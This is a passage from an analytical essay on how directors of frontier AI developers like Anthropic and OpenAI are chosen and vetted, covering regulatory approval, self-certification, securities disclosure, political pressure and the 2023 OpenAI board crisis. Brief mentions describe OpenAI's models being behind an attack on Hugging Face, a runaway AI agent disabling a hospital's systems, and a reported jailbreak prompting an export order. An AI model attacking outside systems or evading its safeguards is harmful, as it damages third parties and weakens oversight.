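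The change is a warning against requiring approval for too many jobs. It is weaker evidence against requiring it for directors of frontier developers, who would surely be among the few people worth checking. The government was also trying to halve the regime's burden on firms as part of a strategy for economic growth, so the plan is better evidence of how much approval burdens firms than of what it prevents.

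### What an approval is worth

Official approval can do harm if people read too much into it. Investors and journalists may ask fewer questions about a director the government has cleared, and after an accident the company could point out that officials had approved its whole board. The risk is greatest where the check was light. The PRA interviewed only 60 people in 2014, and under the later regime it received more than 1,000 applications a year, so unless interviews became far more common, it decided most cases without one. It is hard to tell from 6,323 applications and no refusals whether the regulator settles problems in private or rarely finds any.

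Without regulatory approval, companies may vouch for their own directors, as OpenAI's board does when it rules on its members' independence. Even a modest official check on directors' conflicts of interest and available time would be better, as long as the regulator made clear that it had checked only those things and not the safety of the company's models.

The law can also keep firms responsible for vetting their own directors. British firms have to satisfy themselves that a candidate is fit before they apply for the regulator's consent, and that consent doesn't relieve them of the duty. The Defense Security Service planned to review approved directors' work at least once a year, including whether they attended and prepared for meetings.

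The British government also intends to let regulators make more use of approvals that expire or carry conditions. For AI directors, that may be the most useful idea in the reform. Officials get limited information from a questionnaire and an interview, especially about whether someone will stand up to a popular chief executive. After a year, they could check the board minutes to see whether the director had ever done so.

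## Self-certification, public disclosure and what outsiders can check

Under self-certification, a company chooses its own directors and publishes a statement that each of them meets set criteria. It is liable if the statement is false. This is a lighter requirement than approval by a regulator, which can take months and gives an official the power to refuse a candidate.

### What a certificate would contain

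A workable scheme might run like this:

1. The company publishes its criteria for directors, or adopts criteria set by law.
2. When it appoints a director, it publishes the facts that show the person meets each criterion.
3. It gives its reasons for the choice and lists the person's ties to the company and to its customers, suppliers and rivals.
4. A named person, such as the chair of the nominating committee, signs the certificate after making reasonable inquiries.
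5. The company renews the certificate every year and corrects it within days if a fact changes.
6. The company and the signatory face penalties for false statements.

The company could publish the certificate on the day it appoints the director, and nobody outside the company could veto a nominee. The law could also cover every developer, including Meta and SpaceX. Investors, journalists and courts, who have different skills and motives, would check the certificate's claims.

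Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, defends the broader idea that companies should write and apply their own rules before legislation is passed. He argues that Anthropic understands its technology better than any regulator, but that monitoring is the weak part of its system because companies that discover a failure often prefer to hide it.

Outsiders do check a developer's governance when it discloses the details. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its registration statement with 33 exhibits, which included the kind of details critics had wanted for years. The same day, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Dario Amodei held irrevocable proxies to vote shares belonging to two charities. Two days later, Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explained who could sue the trustees, and Mowshowitz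 concluded that the founders and employees could overrule them.

### Disclosure and liability in American law

Listed companies in the United States already publish much of what a certificate would contain. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require them to disclose each director's jobs over the past five years, certain legal troubles over the past ten, and the experience or skills that led the board to choose that person. Companies must also disclose any deal above $120,000 in which a director has a material interest. Finally, they must name the directors they consider independent and describe the kinds of dealings the board considered in making that judgment.

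These rules now apply to Anthropic. A listed company must also report a new director within four business days and name anyone who had an arrangement with the director for their selection. That should prevent a repeat of the uncertainty over whether the trust chose Chris Liddell.

The SEC does not guarantee that the answers are true. It let the registration statement take effect on November 18, the day Anthropic set the share price (Anthropic, 2026). But Anthropic had to warn buyers that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

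The main deterrent to false disclosure is that people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake, but its directors can defend themselves by proving they investigated with reasonable care.

Public scrutiny can work faster than a lawsuit. In 2012, Yahoo's filings credited Scott Thompson, its new chief executive and a director, with a degree in accounting and computer science. An investor, Third Point, found that the degree was in accounting alone, and Thompson left within two weeks.

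A certificate would add a personal signature, as the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 does for accounts. For each annual and quarterly report, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must certify that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the false certification was willful.

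Prosecutors can struggle to prove what an executive knew. They charged Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, with crimes that included certifying false accounts. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over the fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

Requiring a signature may do more good before executives sign than after, because it gives them a reason to ask subordinates for evidence and keep the answers. A committee chair who had to certify a colleague's conflicts of interest would also want to see the contracts.

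Fitness is harder to certify than accounts because it is largely a matter of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. Investors can still sue if the company didn't believe the opinion or misled them by leaving out facts about its basis. A board that wrote "we believe our directors are fit" would therefore risk little as long as it believed this and hid nothing important.

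Securities law also compensates only investors. A hospital that lost its computer systems to a runaway AI agent could not sue under that law over a director's false certificate. Even investors may find it hard to sue if a company's bylaws bar class actions, as SpaceX's do. A law on AI directors would need to let someone other than investors enforce it, such as a state attorney general.

### Comply or explain

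Britain gives listed companies more freedom. Its Corporate Governance Code sets out how boards should work, and a company must either follow each provision or explain publicly why it hasn't. This approach, known as "comply or explain", dates from 1992.

The code lists circumstances that could compromise a director's independence, including a material business relationship with the company in the past three years and more than nine years on the board. The board may still call such a director independent if it gives a clear explanation. OpenAI could keep David Vélez and Robin Vince under this rule. But if their companies' contracts with OpenAI were material, it would have to explain why running one of its customers did not affect their judgment.

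Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004 and found that compliance with the code rose, but that companies departing from it often gave standard explanations. In separate work, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons to depart from the code outperformed the others. A good explanation can therefore be informative, but readers have to find it among the boilerplate. These findings are old, though Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in 2026 about American registration statements, calling them mostly repetitious but insisting that the important parts still matter.

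The code leaves it to shareholders to punish a weak explanation, which works poorly where a founder controls the vote, as at Meta.

### Writing a criterion that can be false

Certificates and explanations are useful only if they are specific enough to be proved false. Suppose a developer certifies that a retired banker has "relevant experience". A critic objects that the banker has never worked with AI, and the developer replies that banking teaches people about risk. No fact about the banker's career could disprove the certificate, because the developer decides which experience is relevant and how much is enough.

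Anthropic's prospectus has a similar problem. Anthropic wrote that the trust "is intended to operate as" an independent body whose trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Because this describes an intention, it would be true even if no trustee knew anything about AI safety. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 announcement, called the trustees "financially disinterested", which someone could disprove by finding a trustee who owned Anthropic shares.

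Broad missions have the same weakness. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The article also notes that Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force.

"Relevant experience" could become:

> At least one member of the board's safety committee has spent at least two of the past five years either researching the safety of large AI models or holding final responsibility for deciding whether a hazardous product was safe enough to use. The certificate lists the employer, the dates, and either two published papers or two such decisions.

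A reporter could test this by calling the employer, reading the papers or finding out who really made the decisions. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano would probably qualify through their research, and Vas Narasimhan might qualify through his decisions about new medicines. A developer with only retired bankers on its safety committee would have to recruit someone else or admit that it fell short.

Precision has costs. This wording would exclude a former air-accident investigator who might ask better questions than a researcher.

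A precise criterion can also be too easy to meet. Under one of Nasdaq's tests, a director isn't independent if they run a business whose payments to or from the company exceed 5% of the recipient's annual revenue, or $200,000 if that is more. If a developer had $40 billion in annual revenue, a customer could pay it up to $2 billion a year and the customer's chief executive would still pass this test. The board would separately have to consider whether the relationship affected that person's judgment, which is again a matter of opinion.

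Integrity is even harder to define. A company can certify that no court has convicted a nominee of fraud and that it contacted the nominee's last two employers, but it can't certify that the nominee will tell the truth when doing so is damaging.

Liability may also encourage companies to choose easier criteria. OpenAI can be penalized for breaking its Frontier Governance Framework, which Not For Private Gain found to be narrower than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older framework committed OpenAI to working with third parties to evaluate models, while under the newer one it "may solicit and obtain input". The older framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer one is mostly about models it deploys externally.

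OpenAI has kept the Preparedness Framework in effect, so it may simply have limited the new document to what the law required. But a company that faced penalties for false statements about its directors would have a similar reason to promise less. A legislature could reduce this problem by setting minimum criteria and letting companies add to them.

### Which documents are public

#### Anthropic's trust

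Before the share offering, outsiders had to assess the trust from incomplete information. Morley and colleagues summarized its rules in 2023, but readers couldn't compare their summary with the trust agreement. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, AI Lab Watch tried to check Anthropic's claims against the company's charter. The charter contained a threshold of 85% of the general vote, but AI Lab Watch couldn't establish whether this was the override Anthropic had described or whether that override was in the trust agreement.

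Even the list of trustees could be out of date. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that its author didn't learn of Jason Matheny's departure from the trust until months after he left.

On October 7, 2026, loops identified three important agreements that were still secret: the trust agreement, the Voting Agreement and the investors' rights agreement. Nineteen days later, Anthropic published much of what its critics had requested. Rijo's inventory of the exhibits includes:

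- the trust agreement and the founder agreement;
- five charter and bylaw documents;
- an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement;
- the two charity proxies that Dario Amodei holds.

Rijo's inventory doesn't list a Voting Agreement, though the stockholders' agreement may have replaced it. Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including the revenue targets attached to Google's funding. SEC rules let a company redact terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material.

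According to Sharma, the proposed charter lets the trust elect a majority of the board but adds approval requirements for one of those seats. Sharma doesn't identify who gives the approval. If it must come from someone other than the trustees, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

Investors can read the trust agreement but can't necessarily enforce it. Sharma found that outside shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a full year before suing and keep that share throughout the case. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the offering, 10% of the company would be worth $150 billion. The stake required is smaller because some large investors hold non-voting shares, but few investors could meet the threshold alone. Anyone who first bought shares in the offering must wait until November 2027 to sue. The trustees, the company and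 the Founder LLC can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties an outsider would most want to enforce it against.

The public still can't see how the trustees compare candidates. The rules on reporting a director's departure don't cover trustees, so another trustee could leave without the public promptly hearing about it.

#### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI's agreement with California is public, but many of the documents that put it into practice are not. As of September, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not published:

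- the contract terms that let the Safety and Security Committee approve or block company actions on safety;
- the written consent in which the Foundation's board set out the committee's authority;
- the agreement under which the company provides staff and resources to the Foundation;
- the details of its conflict-of-interest policy and its standard for judging independence;
- the members of the company's audit, pay and nominating committees.

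A company can publish documents like these without a share offering. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, has released the agreement for the trust behind it, including rules for appointing and removing trustees. As a charity, the OpenAI Foundation must make its annual tax return available. The return names the foundation's directors and reports some of their financial dealings with the foundation, but it doesn't replace the company's own policies.

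Anthropic has also published a report on its mission, which OpenAI was not known to have done by early December. Daniela Amodei wrote in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. In the report, Anthropic (2026) assessed itself under five headings, such as whether the technical problems of AI safety are solved, and gave the trust about two pages at the end for comment. None of the headings concerns the choice of directors.

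#### Bank supervisors

Bank supervisors publish detailed criteria but very little about individual decisions. Secrecy rules cover the questionnaires, references and interview notes. The ECB counts the candidates who withdraw after a warning but doesn't name them. Confidentiality encourages former employers to be frank and protects people who fail for minor reasons. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the supervisor was too strict or too lenient in a particular case.

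The table compares what the public can see under each gatekeeper. The last row describes a self-certification law of the kind set out above.

| Gatekeeper | Criteria | Evidence about the person | Reasons | Conflicts | Rules for removing the gatekeeper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders of a listed company | Partly; many large funds publish voting policies | Mostly | The board's, briefly; seldom the voters' | Yes, above set thresholds | Nobody removes the owners, but their voting rights are public |
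| Anthropic's trust | None known beyond the trust's purpose | Mostly, since the offering | Very few | Yes, since the offering | Yes, since October 2026 |
| OpenAI's Foundation | Partly, for independence | Career summaries | Briefly | Partly | Partly |
| Bank supervisor | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, in legislation |
| Company under self-certification | Yes | What the law requires and the company adds | Yes | Yes | Depends on the law |

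Securities law accounts for much of the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees became easier to check because the company sold shares to the public, not because the trustees became more willing to disclose information. A legislature could impose similar disclosure duties on private developers, regardless of who chooses their directors.

Self-certification does well in the table partly because the table measures only what is public. The company still selects most of the evidence, and it can publish a full page of reasons while omitting the one that mattered.

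### What a clean record proves

Enron's audit committee would have met a demanding certification standard. Its chair, Robert Jaedicke, was an accounting professor and a former dean of Stanford's business school. Anyone could have verified those credentials, but the company still committed one of the largest accounting frauds in American history.

Gadinis lists scandals from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022 in which insiders knew of the trouble well before the public did. At an AI developer, even insiders may not know. Gadinis notes Anthropic's warning that it may lose sight of its own processes as its Claude models write most of its code. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and realized it only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A certificate that a director signed honestly during that week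 could still have revealed nothing about how well the director was overseeing the company.

A public crisis doesn't necessarily settle the question either. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and Stokel-Walker writes that three years later, people still dispute what happened. Someone who believes Altman misled the board may think the directors did their duty under great pressure, while someone who doesn't may think they nearly destroyed the company without being able to explain why.

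Most directors never face a test like that, so a clean record is weak evidence. Suppose half of all candidates are fit, and there is a 30% chance that a serious crisis tests a director during their term. A fit director handles the crisis well 90% of the time, and an unfit one 40% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show how little an uneventful term reveals. The chance of finishing the term without a failure is:

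- for a fit director, 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.9) = 97%;
- for an unfit director, 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.4) = 82%.

The probability that a director with a clean record is fit is therefore 0.97 ÷ (0.97 + 0.82), or about 54%, barely above the 50% we started with. If we knew that the director had handled a crisis well, the probability would rise to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%.

Developers could disclose how their directors handle smaller tests. Sharma describes one in Anthropic's safety policy, which requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve the company's risk report if its case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk other developers already create. Anthropic could publish each vote with any dissent, and OpenAI could publish the dates and reasons for the two delays that Kolter's committee requested. This would give outsiders some evidence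 of how directors use their judgment, though a director who opposes a minor release may still give way when the company's survival is at stake.

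## Whether government vetting invites political interference

Self-certification gives officials no veto over directors, which is a large part of its appeal to people who distrust the government of the day. A licensing regulator would have that veto, and officials could use it to punish companies that criticize the government and reward those that please it.

### How a veto could become a weapon

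A nominee's fitness is partly a matter of opinion, so an official who dislikes the nominee's politics can claim to be objecting to their integrity or judgment. Governments also want things from AI developers, such as military use of their models or support for a policy, and can use a pending approval to bargain for them. They might never have to refuse anyone, because a company that expected an objection would propose someone the government liked.

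The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, made a similar argument against regulating AI models, saying that a choke point designed with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power". "Inevitably" is too strong, since European supervisors have vetted thousands of bank directors and mostly raise mundane concerns, such as whether a director has enough time for the job. But few of those banks were in a public dispute with their own government, whereas Anthropic has been in one for most of 2026.

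### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

The dispute began over a contract. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms.

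After Anthropic refused to give in, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws on the security of government purchasing.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also approves outside directors at some defense contractors, had already given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, but this did not restrain the politicians above the agency.

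On August 27, Judge Rita Lin struck down the wider bans and the designation under one of the laws, a 2010 statute covering the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. One business day after Hegseth ordered the designation, officials had prepared a four-page memo justifying it. In the memo, Emil Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

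A month later, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on the parallel designation, which Hegseth had made under a 2018 law. The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that overly restricted models could shut down during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority believed the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The judges added that balancing such risks was a job for the president and the secretary.

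On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

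Two courts considered much the same events and disagreed about the government's motive. Lin examined whether the stated danger was real, while the appeals court gave more weight to the officials' judgment of it. If a law let a regulator refuse a director on national security grounds, courts might defer to the regulator as the appeals court did to the officials.

"Trust" would be an even harder problem. By the end of the case before Lin, the government's only remaining reason that applied to Anthropic and not to other developers was a loss of trust, and she ruled that it wasn't enough. But vetting a director largely means deciding whether to trust someone, so a regulator that rejected a nominee as untrustworthy would seem to be doing its job, even if its real objection was political.

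The government did have a serious argument about trust. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If so, anyone who uses a model has to rely heavily on the people who made it, which is also a reason to vet those people carefully.

Trump and Hegseth did all this without any power over Anthropic's board, so having no vetting law did not protect the company. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Vetoing one director would do much less damage, but officials could use the veto whenever a board seat opened.

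### The export order of June 2026

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. It did so through an "is-informed letter", which tells a particular company that it needs a license, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the company disabled both of its latest models and that the government had not published the order.

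Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog expressed doubt that export rules were a good legal fit for the order. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

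Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the order apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, rather than a formal test. It also says the existing quarrel made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The safety concern may well have been genuine, but without a published threshold to compare the decision against, even honest officials couldn't show they would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

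### Pressure without a vetting law

A law gives a formal approval power to a particular office and defines what that office may decide. Officials can apply informal pressure without such a law if they control something the company wants or fears, such as a contract, a grant or a merger decision. The four cases below involve pressure over who runs a company. The government gained a formal power over a board seat only at US Steel.

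| Company | What the government did | Power behind it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Steel, June 2025 | Obtained a "golden share" that lets the president appoint one director and veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters | The president's power to block foreign takeovers, including Nippon Steel's purchase of the company | The takeover went ahead; US Steel later dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after officials objected |
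| Intel, August 2025 | Trump called the chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, "highly CONFLICTED" and demanded his resignation after a senator questioned his ties to Chinese companies | None over the job, but Intel was relying on federal grants | Tan met Trump and stayed; Intel agreed to give the government a stake of about 10% |
| Microsoft, September 2025 | Trump demanded that the company dismiss Lisa Monaco, its president of global affairs and a former Biden administration official | None over the job, but Trump mentioned Microsoft's government contracts | Microsoft did not dismiss Monaco in the weeks that followed |
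| Nvidia, November 2026 | Officials gave the board input on whether Jensen Huang could safely return as chief executive | No known law required their consent | The board reinstated Huang, and Trump claimed credit |

US Steel is the closest precedent for political control of a director. The president's power concerned foreign ownership, but the government used it to obtain a board seat and a say over factories. An AI regulator could do the reverse and approve a director in return for a concession on military contracts. A vetting law would therefore need to forbid conditions unrelated to the director's fitness.

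Intel agreed to the stake only 15 days after Trump's demand. The timing doesn't prove that the demand produced the deal, but the demand very likely affected the negotiations. Microsoft is evidence that a company can sometimes ignore such a demand, at least for a while.

In Nvidia's case, by contrast, the government's influence helped an executive return. NPR reported that the board cited the government's input when it concluded that Huang's return posed no national security risk. A board has good reason to ask officials about a security question that only they can answer. But if officials can clear one executive informally, they can also decline to clear another without applying any criteria or issuing a decision that anyone could appeal.

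Informal pressure has also affected the release of AI models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, at first limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organizations that the government had vetted. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration then reportedly completed its "voluntary" framework for reviewing models in early August but declined to publish it. A Just Security analysis argues that officials could not lawfully have required such permission without authority from Congress.

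These cases weaken the claim that having no vetting law prevents politicians from interfering in company boards. But a vetting law could still do harm, because formal powers make informal threats more believable. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop working with it because of its views. The regulator supervised those insurers, so they had reason to take the pressure seriously. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if it happened, violated the First Amendment.

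A formal approval could occasionally help a company resist political pressure. If an independent regulator had examined Tan's investments and found them acceptable, Intel could have cited that finding when Trump called Tan conflicted. But this would work only if the public believed the regulator was independent of Trump.

### Keeping politicians out of the decision

Lawmakers have several standard ways to protect a regulator's decisions from politics:

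- fixed terms, so that a politician can't dismiss an official over an unwelcome decision;
- narrow written criteria, which limit the grounds for refusing someone;
- written reasons, which show what the official relied on;
- deadlines, which stop an official from blocking a nominee by doing nothing;
- court review, in which a judge can overturn an unlawful refusal.

#### Fixed terms after *Trump v. Slaughter*

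The Supreme Court has removed most of the protection that fixed terms gave federal regulators. In March 2025, Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The reason given in their letters was that their service was "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump's Power Over Independent Agencies*. The law allowed a president to dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

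In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that a president can remove FTC commissioners at will. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor* (2026) explains that the ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected them. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court declined to let Trump remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook. That ruling was narrow and based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

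Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that some offices created by Congress, such as certain federal courts and the Federal Reserve, don't carry executive power. A body that approved or refused directors under a federal statute would be much more like the FTC than like those courts or the Federal Reserve. Congress could still give its head a five-year term, but a president could fire that person the day before a decision on a critic's nominee.

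The ruling also makes European experience a less reliable guide. The EU's treaties forbid governments to instruct the European Central Bank, a protection that Congress probably can't give an American supervisor. A state such as California could try to set up its own panel under its own constitution, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officials. But state politicians have interests too, and developers would probably challenge a state's authority over the boards of companies incorporated elsewhere.

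Congress could instead require the regulator to persuade a judge before blocking a nominee. A president can't dismiss a federal judge, so this would restore much of the lost independence. But the regulator could no longer refuse a nominee for lack of evidence.

#### Criteria, reasons and time

The remaining protections had mixed results in Anthropic's case. Narrow criteria helped because Lin could compare the government's evidence with the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The law also required officials to find that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and Lin noted that the record contained nothing about what alternatives they had considered.

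Written reasons helped too, mainly because Michael wrote so candidly about Anthropic's behavior in the press. A more careful official would have left that out. A duty to give reasons therefore exposes clumsy interference better than skilled interference, though an official who has to invent a respectable reason may struggle to find one that fits the evidence.

The weakness of court review was how long it took. Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9, and the rulings described above came 171 and 200 days later. Lin had temporarily blocked the measures within a month of Trump's announcement, but the Washington court refused to do the same on April 8. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances.

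A large company can survive a 200-day wait, but a nominee with another career probably wouldn't wait that long, and the company would want to fill the seat. Lawmakers could let a nominee serve while an appeal is pending, unless a judge found an urgent danger. A few unfit people might then sit on a board for some months, but officials could no longer block a nominee just by making the process slow.

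### Whether private gatekeepers escape

Politicians can put pressure on a private gatekeeper even though it doesn't need a regulator's permission. OpenAI's Foundation answers to the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware. Neither can veto its directors, but either could criticize a nominee or threaten to sue.

Letitia James's case against the National Rifle Association shows how politics and proper enforcement can mix. While running for attorney general of New York in 2018, James called the group a "terrorist organization". Once in office, she used her authority over nonprofits to sue to dissolve it. People had some reason to suspect her of a political motive, but there was also real misconduct. In 2024 a jury found that Wayne LaPierre, the group's longtime leader, had misspent millions of dollars of its money. The courts dealt with both by ruling out dissolution, the most drastic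 remedy, and letting the rest of the case go ahead.

OpenAI could face a similar situation, in which an attorney general attacks a director partly to win votes but is also right that the director has a serious conflict of interest. A court would require evidence, which protects the director better than an official's discretion would. The Foundation might still drop a controversial candidate rather than spend two years defending one.

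Anthropic's trust has no comparable public supervisor. But the government can pressure Anthropic without involving the trustees, because it buys Anthropic's models and could restrict their export, as it did in June. Shareholders are no better protected, since the value of their shares depends on those purchasing and export decisions.

Boards under this kind of pressure have a reason to choose directors with political connections. Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So studied large American companies and found that share prices tended to rise when a company nominated a politically connected director. In later work, they found that after Republicans won Congress in 1994, companies whose boards had Republican ties received more federal contracts, while those with Democratic ties received fewer. Investors therefore have some reason to value such directors, though the protection they offer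 can disappear after an election.

Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board in February 2026, while the company was negotiating with the Pentagon. Anthropic announced the appointment by listing Liddell's past jobs, including deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term and finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and stressed experience in technology and governance. There is no evidence that anyone chose Liddell for political protection. If protection was part of the aim, it didn't work, since Trump blacklisted Anthropic the same month.

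The motive for such appointments remains. When Anthropic filed to sell its shares, the headline of Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, listed the president alongside the company's finances. A former official can be an excellent director, especially at a company that needs to understand government. But when a gatekeeper fills one of seven seats mainly to please the White House, that leaves one fewer for someone who will question the executives. The board may also become reluctant to replace that director for poor work.

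Private gatekeepers may give in to political pressure even if no official refuses a candidate. They don't have to disclose that they rejected someone for being unpopular in Washington, and they may not even say so among themselves.

### Interference that people can see

Supporters of a public regulator can reply that interference through a formal procedure at least leaves evidence. The supply chain designation produced a memo, a court record and a 59-page ruling that anyone can read. Anthropic lost in one court and won in another, but both courts had to explain their decisions. By contrast, the public knows very little of what officials told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 or told Nvidia's board about Huang.

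The reply is persuasive for open refusals, but most interference may happen before one is issued. If an AI regulator warned companies privately before refusing anyone, as bank supervisors do, an official could block a critic with a phone call. The public would see only that the company had changed its mind, and the nominee might prefer to keep the matter private.

Counting refusals wouldn't reveal much either, because the industry has so few directors. Suppose developers propose eight people in a year, two of them from a company in dispute with the government. If the regulator refuses one nominee for reasons unrelated to the dispute, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the nominee is from that company. If it refuses two, there is a 1 in 28 chance that both are. It could take years to distinguish a suspicious pattern from chance.

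The public would need to see the reasons for individual decisions. A law could require the regulator to record every warning and every contact with a politician about a nominee, and to give the nominee a copy. An inspector or a congressional committee could examine the records in confidence, and the regulator could publish its reasons when the nominee agreed. Officials could still break these rules, but they would have to falsify the record or persuade colleagues to keep quiet.

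## Whether insiders end up choosing their own overseers

A gatekeeper that stands up to politicians can still give way to the company's own managers. Managers have no vote when Anthropic's trust fills a board seat, and OpenAI's chief executive is only one of the eleven Foundation directors who appoint the company's board. But managers can influence the choice in other ways:

- They can suggest candidates, so that the gatekeeper picks from people they already like.
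- They can control what the gatekeeper learns about the company and its directors.
- They can offer jobs to the gatekeeper's members.
- They can threaten to leave, and take the staff with them, unless directors they oppose step down.
- They can get the rules rewritten, as Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to do with the trust's powers.

At OpenAI in November 2023, managers opposed the board by using information, threatening to leave and suggesting names, even though the board had full legal power to dismiss them.

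### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and its members chose their own successors. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, held two of the six seats. The other directors were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, an AI policy expert; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora.

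Much of what the public knows about that month comes from the *Musk v. Altman* trial, in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. The jury rejected Musk's case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but by then most of the people involved in the dismissal had testified under oath.

They described a board that struggled to find out what was happening in its own company. Toner learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her (Robertson and Lopatto, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the California news site Piedmont Exedra. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers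 had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

Because the directors didn't trust Altman's account, they relied on people who worked for him. Sutskever had been weighing his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That fall he sent the other three directors memos based on some 70 pages of internal messages and personnel documents, some of which came from Murati. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever used disappearing messages and that another director remembered him as terrified.

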